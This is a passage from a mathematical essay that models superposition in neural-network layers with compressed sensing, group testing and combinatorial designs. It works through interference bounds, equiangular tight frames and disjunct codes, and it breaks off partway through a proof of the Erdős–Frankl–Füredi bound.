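# Combinatorial Designs, Group Testing and Compressed Sensing as Models of How Neural Networks Code Features

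## Features, neurons and the shared coding problem

In superposition, an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. It represents each property with several neurons, each of which also helps represent other properties. The idea comes from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work internally, but the mathematics is older. A table can record which neurons represent which properties, and the same kind of table has been used by engineers who reconstruct signals from too few measurements, doctors who screen many blood samples with few tests, and mathematicians who arrange sets so that they overlap evenly. Their theorems bear on how much the properties interfere with one another, how evenly they share neurons, and how to recover them from the neurons' activity.

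### Neurons and features

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A layer of n neurons therefore turns every input into a list of n activations, which is a point in an n-dimensional activation space.

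A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that is active on only some inputs, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". Let F be the number of features and k the number active at once. Features are sparse when k is small compared with F. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical situation as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

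Interpretability researchers would like each neuron to stand for one feature, so that they could read a network neuron by neuron, but neurons mostly don't work this way. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire for both poetry and dice. It also reports that when the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. One proposed reason for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must serve more than one feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small trained networks.

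### The code matrix

Suppose that feature i, when active with value 1, pushes each neuron up or down by some fixed amount. Set these amounts out in a table with one row per neuron and one column per feature. The table is the code matrix A, and its column aᵢ is the direction of feature i in activation space. When several features are active their pushes add, so the neurons receive

h = Ax = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + x_F a_F,

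where x lists the F feature values, most of them zero. That a real network's activations come close to such a sum is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Much evidence supports it, though exceptions probably exist.

With F larger than n, different lists x can give the same h. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so dark red (one third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue). If at most two of the three colours may be present, each point in the plane can come from only one list x, but this rules out salmon and white, which need all three.

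The inner product of two directions, ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. It is zero when the directions are orthogonal, that is, at right angles, and n dimensions have room for at most n nonzero directions that are all orthogonal to one another. The inner product also gives the size of the leak from one feature into another. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with aᵢ, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the result into signal and interference:

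⟨aᵢ, h⟩ = ‖aᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ xⱼ.

The first term is the feature's value times the squared length of its direction aᵢ. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with aᵢ.

### The same table in three fields

Compressed sensing took its name from work published in 2006, and its basic problem is the equation above. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (Kutyniok, 2012) describes the problem as finding x from the measurements y = Ax when there are fewer measurements than unknowns. Ordinary algebra leaves infinitely many candidates. Knowing that x has at most k nonzero entries can single out the right one, and optimization algorithms can often find it. In this setting, the code matrix is the measurement matrix A, and active features add as real numbers.

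Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 as a way to screen American soldiers for syphilis by testing mixed blood from many of them at once. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, while a positive one means that at least one soldier is infected. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the modern form, in which a matrix of zeros and ones records whose blood goes into which test. Infected samples combine by logical OR, so one in a pool gives the same positive result as five. Aldridge and colleagues call group testing a nonlinear "Boolean counterpart" of compressed sensing. They concentrate on tests that the designer fixes in advance and can run in parallel, which is also how the neurons of a layer work.

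Design theory studies families of subsets, called blocks, of a set of points. An incidence matrix represents such a family with a row for each point, a column for each block, and a 1 wherever the point belongs to the block. If the points are neurons, each block is a codeword, the set of neurons that one feature drives strongly. The theory has no active features or decoder. In a combinatorial design, all blocks have the same size and every pair of points lies together in the same number of blocks, so the theory controls column sizes and overlaps directly. *An asymptotic existence result on compressed sensing matrices* (Bryant and Ó Catháin, 2014) builds measurement matrices from pairwise balanced designs, a related kind of design whose blocks may differ in size, and gives the number of nonzero entries the matrices recover as a simple function of the design's parameters.

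| Neural network | Compressed sensing | Group testing | Design theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron (n of them) | measurement | test | point |
| feature (F) | entry of the signal | item | block |
| active feature (k) | nonzero entry | defective item | none |
| code matrix | measurement matrix | test matrix | incidence matrix |
| how active features combine | sum | OR | none |
| neurons per feature (w) | nonzero entries per column | tests per item | block size |
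| features per neuron (r) | nonzero entries per row | items per test | blocks per point |

A small design with six neurons and ten features shows how much the combination rule matters. The features have the codewords 123, 124, 135, 146, 156, 236, 245, 256, 345 and 346, and every active feature has the value 1. If features 123 and 146 are active, neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 come on under OR, but four other pairs of features, such as 124 and 236, would switch on the same five neurons. Under addition, neuron 1 receives 2 and the other four receive 1, and no other pair produces that pattern. Each of the 45 possible pairs produces a unique pattern under addition, but only 15 do under OR.

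### Counting the ones

In this example every feature uses w = 3 neurons and every neuron serves r = 5 features, which makes the code biregular. The four numbers F, n, w and r are not independent. Count the ones in the matrix by columns: there are F columns with w ones each, so the total is F·w. Count them by rows and the total is n·r. Both counts cover the same ones, so

F·w = n·r,

and indeed 10 × 3 = 6 × 5. It follows that r = w·F/n. Doubling the number of features without adding neurons or shortening codewords doubles the load on each neuron.

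The identity still holds for any table of zeros and ones if w and r are averages, so satisfying it is not evidence of regularity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 ReLU neurons on 100 features and found averages of 5.5 neurons per feature and 10.9 features per neuron, which agree with the identity up to rounding. The narrow spread is the informative finding, with 5 to 7 neurons for every feature and 10 to 12 features for every neuron.

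When the columns contain only zeros and ones, the inner product of two of them is simply the number of neurons that the two features share. This number is their overlap, and λ denotes the largest overlap in a code. In the ten-feature example λ = 2. (Design theorists use the letter differently, for the number of blocks that contain a given pair of points.)

### Where a ReLU layer fits

A ReLU layer comes closest to compressed sensing, because the contributions of active features add before the ReLU is applied. A single ReLU neuron does not compute OR, because its output has no upper limit and two active features in a pool give 2 instead of 1. Two neurons with the same inputs can compute OR together, since ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 0 when s, the number of active features in the pool, is zero and 1 when s is any larger whole number.

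If feature values and weights are all 0 or 1, each neuron counts the active features in its pool. Aldridge and colleagues call this kind of measurement quantitative group testing, in which each test returns the number of defective items, and note that it is also compressed sensing with a binary matrix and a binary signal. Quantitative group testing, the closest match to an idealized ReLU layer, therefore belongs to both fields.

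Real layers fit these models less neatly, partly because trained weights are not just zeros and ones. In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, weights on a codeword average 0.34 and weights off it average −0.02, so an active feature slightly suppresses the neurons it does not use, and the ReLU then sets those neurons to zero unless another feature activates them. Pooled blood tests have no equivalent of this suppression. A test designer also chooses the matrix before anyone decodes the results, while training adjusts code and decoder together. Compressed sensing lets the decoder run a long optimization, but the next layer of a network can only compute weighted sums and apply a ReLU to each.

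### A definition of superposition

Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. The first is overlap: every feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set. The second is recoverability: a single decoder, meaning a procedure that estimates x from h, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε. They measure recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains,

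R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature),

where the mean squared error is the average over inputs of the squared difference between estimate and true value. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's mean scores 0. The tolerance requires R² ≥ 1 − ε. If a linear readout (one fixed weighted sum of the neurons per feature, plus a constant) can reach this score, the feature is in linear superposition. If only other decoders can, the superposition is non-linear.

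Superposition usually means that feature directions overlap and a decoder can read back more features than there are neurons. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also requires that features outnumber dimensions. Without that requirement, two overlapping directions in a plane would count as superposition, even though there are no more features than neurons.

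### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case in full. Two independent features x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The code has a single dimension and gives the features opposite signs, so h = x₁ − x₂. This is the value before any ReLU, so it may be negative. The decoder estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

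| x₁, x₂ | Probability | h | Decoder returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

The decoder errs only when both features are active. They then cancel, and no decoder of any kind could tell the result from silence. The mean squared error on each feature is therefore p², while the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

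R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 the decoder explains 89% of the variance, and at p = 0.01 about 99%.

Each feature has variance v = p(1 − p). The covariance of x₁ with h is v and the variance of h is 2v, so the best linear estimate of x₁ is p + h/2, which explains v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2 of the variance of x₁. A linear readout also explains half the variance of x₂, and both fractions stay the same however rare the features become. The ReLU decoder is better than the best linear readout whenever p is below 1/3.

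A code that avoids sharing gives the whole dimension to x₁ and always guesses the mean for x₂, so its total squared error is p(1 − p). The linear readout of the shared code has an error of v/2 on each feature, which also totals p(1 − p), so with a linear readout, sharing the dimension doesn't reduce the error. The ReLU decoder's total is 2p², which is smaller for p below 1/3, and all of that improvement comes from the nonlinearity. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) generalizes this comparison to features whose values vary when they are active. Adding a feature as the opposite of an existing one reduces the error in proportion to its firing probability and increases it in proportion to the square of that probability, so for independent and rarely active features a layer without superposition is never optimal.

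The linear readout does better if the goal is only to decide which features are active. Its estimate of x₁ is p + 1/2 when x₁ alone is active and p or less in every other case, so a threshold between p and p + 1/2 reproduces the ReLU decoder's answers exactly. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) distinguishes this goal, called support recovery, from reconstructing the features' values. When features outnumber neurons, a linear readout can never reconstruct the values exactly, but a threshold on a linear score can be enough to identify exactly which features are active.

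### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features, does not by itself show superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample. If two neurons store one feature each and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the feature directions become (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and both neurons respond to both features. The inner product of the directions is still zero, so the features do not interfere, and a linear readout recovers both values perfectly, with x₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2.

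Mixed neurons can even be the sensible way to solve a task. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learns to multiply two numbers x and y. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, the network only needs to approximate two squares, and its neurons respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would call these neurons polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions.

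Rotating the whole code leaves inner products unchanged, so the borrowed results about interference hold in any coordinate system. But codewords, w, r and λ depend on which neurons a feature drives, so a rotation does not preserve them. They make sense only where something singles out the individual neurons, as a ReLU does by acting on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis.

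### Three questions for trained networks

Inner products alone determine how much interference is unavoidable when F directions share n dimensions, and how close trained networks come to that minimum.

A network's code could be regular, so that each feature uses about the same number of neurons, each neuron serves about the same number of features, and any two features share few neurons. Training could also leave these properties to chance. Small overlaps help make a code k-disjunct, meaning that no codeword lies inside the union of k others. Group testers rely on this property to read OR outcomes without mistakes.

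With two features in one dimension, a ReLU was enough to recover their values, but a linear readout was not. With thousands of features and many active at once, it is less obvious whether a weighted sum and a ReLU are still enough or whether recovery requires the heavier optimization methods of compressed sensing.

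## Theorems on how far apart feature directions can be

Features interfere when their directions overlap, and some must overlap once F exceeds n. Two classical results give lower bounds on the overlap, one for the total over all pairs of features and the other for the worst pair. Both assume that the directions are unit vectors, so the inner product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them.

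### The total-overlap bound

The proof uses the Gram matrix G = AᵀA, which has a row and a column for each feature and the inner product ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ in row i and column j. Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the eigenvalues of G, which are the factors by which G scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change.

1. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, because ⟨aᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is the squared length of aᵢ. The diagonal therefore adds up to F. This sum, the trace, always equals the sum of the eigenvalues.
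2. The code matrix has only n rows, so G has rank at most n. In other words, at most n of its F eigenvalues differ from zero.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, n numbers with sum F have squares that add up to at least F²/n. The minimum occurs when each number equals F/n.
4. In a symmetric matrix the squared entries have the same total as the squared eigenvalues, so the squared entries of G add up to at least F²/n.
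5. The diagonal contributes F to that total, and the rest is overlap between different features:

Σ_{i≠j} ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² ≥ F²/n − F = F(F − n)/n.

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Dividing it by F gives the average total squared overlap per feature, which is at least F/n − 1. With 100 features and 50 neurons, a feature's squared overlaps with the other 99 add up to at least 1 on average, and 1 is the squared length of each feature's direction.

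A code meets the bound exactly when all n eigenvalues are equal, that is, when AAᵀ = (F/n)I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a code is called a tight frame. Each neuron's squared weights then add up to F/n, and the weight lists of any two neurons are orthogonal. Benedetto and Fickus proved in 2003 that tight frames of F unit-length vectors exist for every F ≥ n, and significant interest in such frames began with this result, according to *Frame potential for finite dimensional Banach spaces* (2018).

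Directions in a tight frame can overlap by very different amounts. Five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame in the plane, although neighbours overlap by 0.31 and non-neighbours by −0.81. In a more extreme case, 100 features share 50 neurons, one pair per neuron, and both features in a pair have the same direction. Each feature then has an overlap of 1 with its partner and 0 with the rest, so the total is 100, the minimum possible, yet no decoder can tell partners apart. Minimizing the total therefore does not limit the worst overlap, which needs a separate bound.

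### The Welch bound

There are F(F − 1) ordered pairs of different features. Dividing the total by this number shows that the average squared overlap is at least (F − n)/(n(F − 1)). The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average, so the coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap in the code, satisfies

μ ≥ √((F − n)/(n(F − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in work on sets of signals. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, show that equality holds only if the code is a tight frame, which makes the average as small as possible, and all overlaps have the same absolute value, which makes the largest equal to the average. A code with both properties is called an equiangular tight frame.

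For F = 100 and n = 50, the bound is √(1/99), or about 0.10. For comparison, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two random directions is 1/√50, or about 0.14. To derive this, we can rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, which makes the overlap equal to the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's 50 coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square has an expected value of 1/50.

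The Welch bound is a lower bound on the maximum overlap, while 0.14 is a typical overlap, so comparing the two makes random directions look closer to optimal than they are. Among the 4,950 pairs in a random code of this size, the largest overlap is usually around 0.5, five times the bound. Random codes do better on the total, whose expected value is F(F − 1)/n, or 198 here, about twice the minimum of 100. With 1,000 features in the same 50 dimensions, the expected total exceeds the minimum by only 5%.

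### Equiangular frames and combinatorial designs

Whether a code can meet the Welch bound depends on F and n. Strohmer and Heath give an example where no code can. For five directions in three dimensions, the bound is 1/√6, about 0.41, but the best arrangement has a coherence of 1/√5, about 0.45. Six directions can have the same coherence, because the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron form an equiangular tight frame with overlaps of exactly 1/√5.

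*Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) explains that the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ of a real equiangular tight frame must be linearly independent. They all belong to the space of symmetric n × n matrices, which has n(n + 1)/2 dimensions, so F cannot exceed n(n + 1)/2.

The other restrictions are arithmetic and come from combinatorics. We can flip the signs of some directions so that all have a positive overlap with the last one, and then remove the last. We then draw a graph with a point for each remaining direction, joining two points when their directions have a negative overlap. This graph is strongly regular, which means that every point has the same number of neighbours and the number of neighbours two points share depends only on whether they are joined. This regularity is similar to that of a combinatorial design, and it requires certain quantities to be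 whole numbers. If F is greater than n + 1 and different from 2n, the reciprocal of the Welch bound must be an odd whole number, both for F directions in n dimensions and for F directions in F − n dimensions. If F = 2n, then n must be odd and 2n − 1 must be a sum of two squares.

Since 50 is even, no real code with 100 features and 50 neurons reaches the bound. These conditions rule out every F above 51 for n = 50. Some nearby sizes do reach the bound, and Fickus and Mixon list frames with 98 directions in 49 dimensions, 102 in 51 and 100 in 45. The last has overlaps of 1/9, and a network with 50 neurons could use it by leaving five of them idle. The best possible coherence for 100 features in 50 neurons therefore lies between 0.1005 and 0.1111, so the bound is still a good estimate here.

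Such frames are rare. In Fickus and Mixon's table, only 18 pairs (F, n) with F above 2n and n up to 50 pass the arithmetic tests. When they compiled it, mathematicians had constructed frames for ten of these pairs, ruled them out for three and not settled the other five.

Designs also supply the frames themselves. According to Fickus and Mixon, every known infinite family of nontrivial equiangular tight frames is based on some kind of combinatorial design. Fickus, Mixon and Tremain (2010), in *Steiner equiangular tight frames*, give a construction that uses Steiner systems, designs in which every pair of points lies together in exactly one block. Their example with the Fano plane is small enough to write out. The Fano plane has seven points and seven lines, 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Take the points as neurons and let four features share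 each line as their codeword. On the three neurons of the line, the four features have the weights

(+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +),

each divided by √3 so that the direction has length one. Two features on the same line agree in one sign and disagree in two, which gives an overlap of −1/3. Features on different lines share a single neuron, so their overlap is 1/3 or −1/3. The code therefore has 28 features in seven neurons, the most that the dimension count allows, and its coherence of 1/3 equals the Welch bound. It is also sparse and regular, with three neurons per feature and twelve features per neuron.

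Without the signs, the four features on a line would be identical. The example also shows that coherence can be as small as possible even when λ, the largest number of neurons that two features share, is as large as possible. Here λ is three, because features on the same line share all three of their neurons.

### Packing exponentially many directions

A network may not need the smallest possible coherence. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal if their cosine lies between −ε and ε. For a fixed ε, the number of directions that are ε-almost orthogonal to one another can grow exponentially with the dimension of the space.

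This follows from a lemma that Johnson and Lindenstrauss published in 1984. Any F points can move into a space with about (log F)/ε² dimensions while the distances between them change by only a small fraction. If the points are the ends of F orthogonal unit vectors, their images are still nearly orthogonal. A direct argument with random directions gives explicit numbers. The probability that two random directions in n dimensions overlap by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). With fewer than F²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds ε is below F²·exp(−nε²/2). If

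F ≤ exp(nε²/4),

that chance is less than 1, so at least one arrangement has no overlap above ε.

The Welch bound gives an upper limit on the number of directions, F. When nε² is below 1, F is at most n(1 − ε²)/(1 − nε²). For n = 50 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 99. The next table applies both formulas to the widths of three language models from Luisto's survey.

| Dimensions | Language model | Most directions possible with overlaps up to 0.01 | Directions guaranteed with overlaps up to 0.1 |
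|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 (small) | 831 | 6 |
| 4,096 | LLaMA-1 (7B) | 6,936 | about 28,000 |
| 12,288 | GPT-3 | no limit from the Welch bound | about 2 × 10¹³ |

The guarantee of six directions in 768 dimensions is useless, since 768 orthogonal directions exist. Luisto likewise warns that Johnson–Lindenstrauss-type estimates are poor below several thousand dimensions. The number of directions grows exponentially with n only once ε is well above 1/√n. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model as wide as GPT-2 can fit barely more directions than it has dimensions.

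### Why separated directions can still have ambiguous sums

These results all concern pairs of directions, but a layer receives the sum of several. The red, green and blue directions of the colour example, which lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, show the difference. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2. The squared overlaps add up to 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, which equals F(F − n)/n, and the coherence of 1/2 equals the Welch bound, so no three directions in a plane can be better separated.

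If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the inner products of h with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU removes the negative ones, so Shi and colleagues note that recovery is exact for every positive t. If all three features are active with value t, they cancel to give h = 0, and no decoder can distinguish this from having no active features. If features may also take negative values, recovery can fail with only two active features, because features 1 and 2 at value 1 produce the same h as feature 3 at value −1.

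The Fano-plane code has the same weakness. The four sign patterns on a line add up to zero in every position, so four active features out of 28 can give the same result as no active features. Fickus and colleagues asked whether the symmetry of equiangular tight frames makes them better for compressed sensing than their coherence alone guarantees. A coherence of μ guarantees that any K directions are linearly independent, so that no combination of them cancels, as long as (K − 1)μ is below 1. With μ = 1/3, this covers three directions, and the code fails at four. Every frame that their method produces also fails at the first K the guarantee doesn't cover, so the guarantee from coherence cannot be improved for these codes.

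Low coherence still keeps interference small when few features are active. If k features are active and no value exceeds 1 in size, the interference on any one feature is at most kμ. At a coherence of about 0.1, four active features cause interference of at most about 0.4. But μ is at least about 1/√(2n) once F reaches 2n, so this argument only covers k up to roughly the square root of the number of neurons. Stronger guarantees in compressed sensing come from examining whole groups of directions instead of pairs.

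### The error of a linear readout

The total-overlap bound also limits how accurately a linear readout can reconstruct feature values. Assume that the features have mean zero and equal variance σ² and that they are uncorrelated. A tied readout estimates each feature by the inner product of h with the feature's own direction, so its list of estimates is AᵀAx = Gx and its error is (G − I)x. The expected squared error, added up over all features, is σ² times the total squared overlap. It is therefore at least

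σ²F(F − n)/n.

An untied readout may use a different direction vᵢ for each feature. Its estimates are Mx with M = VᵀA, where the columns of V are the directions vᵢ. The matrix M has rank at most n, so it sends at least F − n orthogonal directions of feature space to zero. It misses everything that the features do along those directions, and the expected squared error is at least

σ²(F − n).

For 100 features and 50 neurons, the tied readout has an error of at least 100σ² and the untied one at least 50σ². Guessing zero for every feature also has an error of 100σ², so the tied readout is no better than ignoring the neurons. It is worse when there are more than twice as many features as neurons (F > 2n).

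With a tight frame, the untied readout reaches its minimum by multiplying the tied estimates by n/F, here one half. This halves both the interference and the reported value of every feature. Borobia and colleagues show that this shrinking explains how the untied readout gets below the tied bound. If a readout must report each feature at full strength, every diagonal entry of M is 1, so M has trace F and rank at most n. By the same trace and rank argument used for G, total squared interference is again at least F(F − n)/n for any readout directions.

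The theorem limits the ratio of interference to signal, which they illustrate with the three directions at 120 degrees. Scaling the three estimates by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 reduces the largest interference term to 1/20, far below the Welch bound of 1/2. Rescaling each estimate to full strength returns the largest term to exactly 1/2.

The untied bound also explains the result for two features in one dimension, where the best linear readout recovered half the variance of each feature however rare the features were. The total variance is Fσ², and at least (F − n)σ² of it remains as error, so a linear readout explains at most n/F of the variance on average, which is one half when F = 2 and n = 1. Sparsity does not affect this limit because the expected error of a linear readout depends only on the features' variances and correlations. A ReLU decoder is not subject to the limit because it can remove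 small interference on inactive features.

### Why the bounds do not predict what training finds

These theorems apply to every code of a given size, including codes no one has thought of. For example, a report of 100 unit-length feature directions in 50 dimensions with no overlap above 0.09 must be wrong, regardless of the network or how it was trained.

Within these limits, though, the theorems often don't distinguish between codes. Every code whose directions span all n dimensions has an error of σ²(F − n) with its best linear readout. This includes random directions and equiangular tight frames. It also includes a code that gives n features a neuron each and drops the rest (a dropped feature has a direction of length zero), so superposition has no advantage by this measure.

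Total squared overlap is only slightly more selective. *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (2014) discusses a theorem by Benedetto and Fickus, which implies that for F ≥ n every local minimum of this quantity among unit-length directions is a tight frame. A training process that did nothing except reduce the total could therefore settle only on a tight frame, which might be well spread or might be the code that puts pairs of features on the same neuron.

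Real training instead minimizes a loss that depends on how often features are active, which ones occur together and how much each error matters. Elhage and colleagues' small networks learned different arrangements of feature directions when these factors were set differently. Correlations can even remove interference between features, because a linear readout can recover all F features without error if their values always stay in a suitable n-dimensional subspace.

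A network may not spread its vectors out even when it has room to make them nearly orthogonal. Luisto measured the cosines between the input embeddings of language models, which are the vectors that represent words and word fragments before any context is added. The average cosine was 0.27 for the small GPT-2 and 0.44 for one version of BERT, while cosines between random vectors in 768 dimensions would average zero, with a typical size of 0.04. An embedding probably combines many features, so these numbers do not measure overlap between individual features. But they fit Luisto's observation that a language model has to capture similarities between words as well as differences, a goal the theorems do not include.

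## Theorems on binary codes from group testing and design theory

The overlap bounds for directions hold for any weights a feature has on the neurons. In a binary code, each feature either activates a given neuron or has no effect on it. We can then work out which sets of active features a layer can distinguish, how many neurons this requires, and how many neurons each feature should use.

### Superimposed codes before neural networks

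Dorfman's scheme of 1943 put each soldier's blood into exactly one of several pools and then retested everyone in a positive pool individually. With F soldiers of whom k are infected, the best number of pools is √(Fk), and Aldridge and colleagues calculate that the scheme then needs at most 2√(Fk) tests. For 10,000 soldiers and four infections, that is at most 400 tests. But the second round depends on the results of the first, and a layer of neurons has only one round. Identifying the infections in one round with fewer tests than soldiers requires putting some samples into several pools.

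William Kautz and Richard Singleton studied codes of this kind in 1964 and called them superimposed codes. One early application was searching punch cards, where each subject had its own pattern of holes and a card about several subjects carried all their patterns on top of one another.

*Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) summarizes a memory that David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins built on a similar principle in 1969. The network stores pairs of binary patterns by switching on the connections between units that are active together, and part of a pattern then reactivates the rest. Each connection is either on or off, so many stored pairs can share it. Günther Palm showed in 1980 that this kind of memory holds the most patterns when each pattern activates about log₂ n of the n units.

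The Bloom filter, introduced by Burton Bloom in 1970, is a compact record of which items belong to a set. Google's Bigtable database uses Bloom filters to avoid searching its disks for records that aren't there. As *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters* (Rae, Bartunov and Lillicrap, 2019) describes, the filter is a row of n bits, all 0 at first. Several hash functions map each item to w random-looking positions in the row. To store an item, the computer sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look an item up, it checks whether all those bits are 1. The bits correspond to neurons in a neural network, the items that could be stored correspond to features, and the k stored items correspond to the active features.

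### A decoder that checks whether all the neurons are on

The lookup rule of a Bloom filter can be applied to any binary code. Under this rule, a feature counts as active exactly when every neuron in its codeword is on, meaning above zero. Group testers use the same rule when they clear everyone who appears in a negative pool and treat everyone else as infected. Aldridge and colleagues call it COMP, though "all-on decoder" is more descriptive.

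This decoder never misses an active feature, because an active feature switches on all its own neurons. Its only possible error is a false positive, which occurs when the active features together switch on every neuron of an inactive one. If at most k features are active, the decoder is therefore always right exactly when the code is k-disjunct, meaning that no codeword lies inside the union of k others.

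A simple condition on the overlap λ guarantees this. Suppose that every codeword has w neurons and that k features are active. Each of them shares at most λ neurons with a given inactive feature, so together they switch on at most kλ of its neurons. If

kλ < w,

at least one of its neurons stays off, and the decoder correctly leaves the feature out.

The ten-feature code from the introduction has w = 3 and λ = 2, so it satisfies the condition only for k = 1. When features 123 and 146 are active, the neurons they switch on also contain the codewords 124, 236 and 346, so the decoder reports five features instead of two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose every feature has one private neuron and one neuron that it shares with all the others. Then w = 2 and λ = 1, which satisfy the condition only for k = 1, but the private neurons prevent any codeword from lying inside a union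 of others.

A better decoder can sometimes succeed where the all-on decoder fails, because it only needs different active sets to produce different patterns. The gain is limited when neurons are only on or off. Aldridge and colleagues cite Chen and Hwang's theorem that if all sets of 2k features produce different patterns, adding at most one neuron makes the code k-disjunct. So even the best decoder can handle at most about twice as many active features as the all-on decoder on nearly the same code.

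### The affine plane of order 3

A code with nine neurons and twelve features illustrates both the guarantee and its limit. The neurons are arranged in a square, with 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 7, 8, 9 at the bottom. The codewords are the three rows, the three columns and the six diagonals, including those that wrap around from one side of the square to the other.

| Parallel class | Codewords |
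|---|---|
| Rows | 123, 456, 789 |
| Columns | 147, 258, 369 |
| Falling diagonals | 159, 267, 348 |
| Rising diagonals | 168, 249, 357 |

Geometers call this the affine plane of order 3 and call its codewords lines. Two lines in the same class are parallel and share no neuron, while two lines from different classes share exactly one. Here w = 3, r = 4 and λ = 1.

Any two active features turn on at most two of another feature's three neurons, so the all-on decoder identifies any two active features. For example, if 123 and 147 are active, neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 are on, and every other line has at least one neuron off.

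The guarantee does not extend to three active features. The three rows together switch on all nine neurons, so the decoder reports all twelve features. Adding the contributions does not help, because the three rows give every neuron exactly 1, as do the three columns and each class of diagonals. The sums are therefore identical for all four parallel classes, and no decoder can tell them apart.

Addition makes a large difference for most other triples. If each neuron is only on or off, just 72 of the 220 possible triples of the twelve features can be identified. These are the triples whose lines form a triangle with three different corners, and the all-on decoder identifies all 72 correctly. Each of the remaining 148 triples switches on the same neurons as at least three other triples.

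Under addition, two triples can have the same sums only if the code matrix sends their difference to zero. The matrix has rank nine, so the lists it sends to zero form a three-dimensional space. In each of these lists, the three lines of a parallel class share one value, and the four class values add up to zero. Two different triples can differ by such a list only if both are complete parallel classes. The other 216 triples therefore have unique sums, so a layer that adds can in principle distinguish three times as many triples as a layer that reports only on or off.

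### The smallest codes with a guarantee

Affine planes exist for every order q that is a power of a prime. Each has q² neurons and q² + q lines of q neurons. Any two lines share at most one neuron, so the lines form a (q − 1)-disjunct code. In 1985 Paul Erdős, Péter Frankl and Zoltán Füredi conjectured that no layer with fewer than q² neurons can have a (q − 1)-disjunct code for more features than it has neurons. *Cover-free families on graphs* (2026) explains that the cover-free families they wrote about are disjunct codes under another name.

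Two results of October 2026 settled the question. Huang and Liu (2026), in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, proved that such a code needs at least k² + k + 2 neurons, which is correct to leading order. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, then proved the exact form:

if F > n and the code is k-disjunct, then n ≥ (k + 1)².

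For k = 2 the minimum is nine neurons, which the affine plane of order 3 achieves. The proof relies on the same kind of coincidence that makes this plane's parallel classes indistinguishable.

1. With more features than neurons, the columns of the code matrix are linearly dependent. Some group P of codewords, with positive weights, therefore gives every neuron x the same total Mₓ as a separate group N. Let a be the sum of the weights in P and b the sum in N, and name the groups so that a ≥ b.
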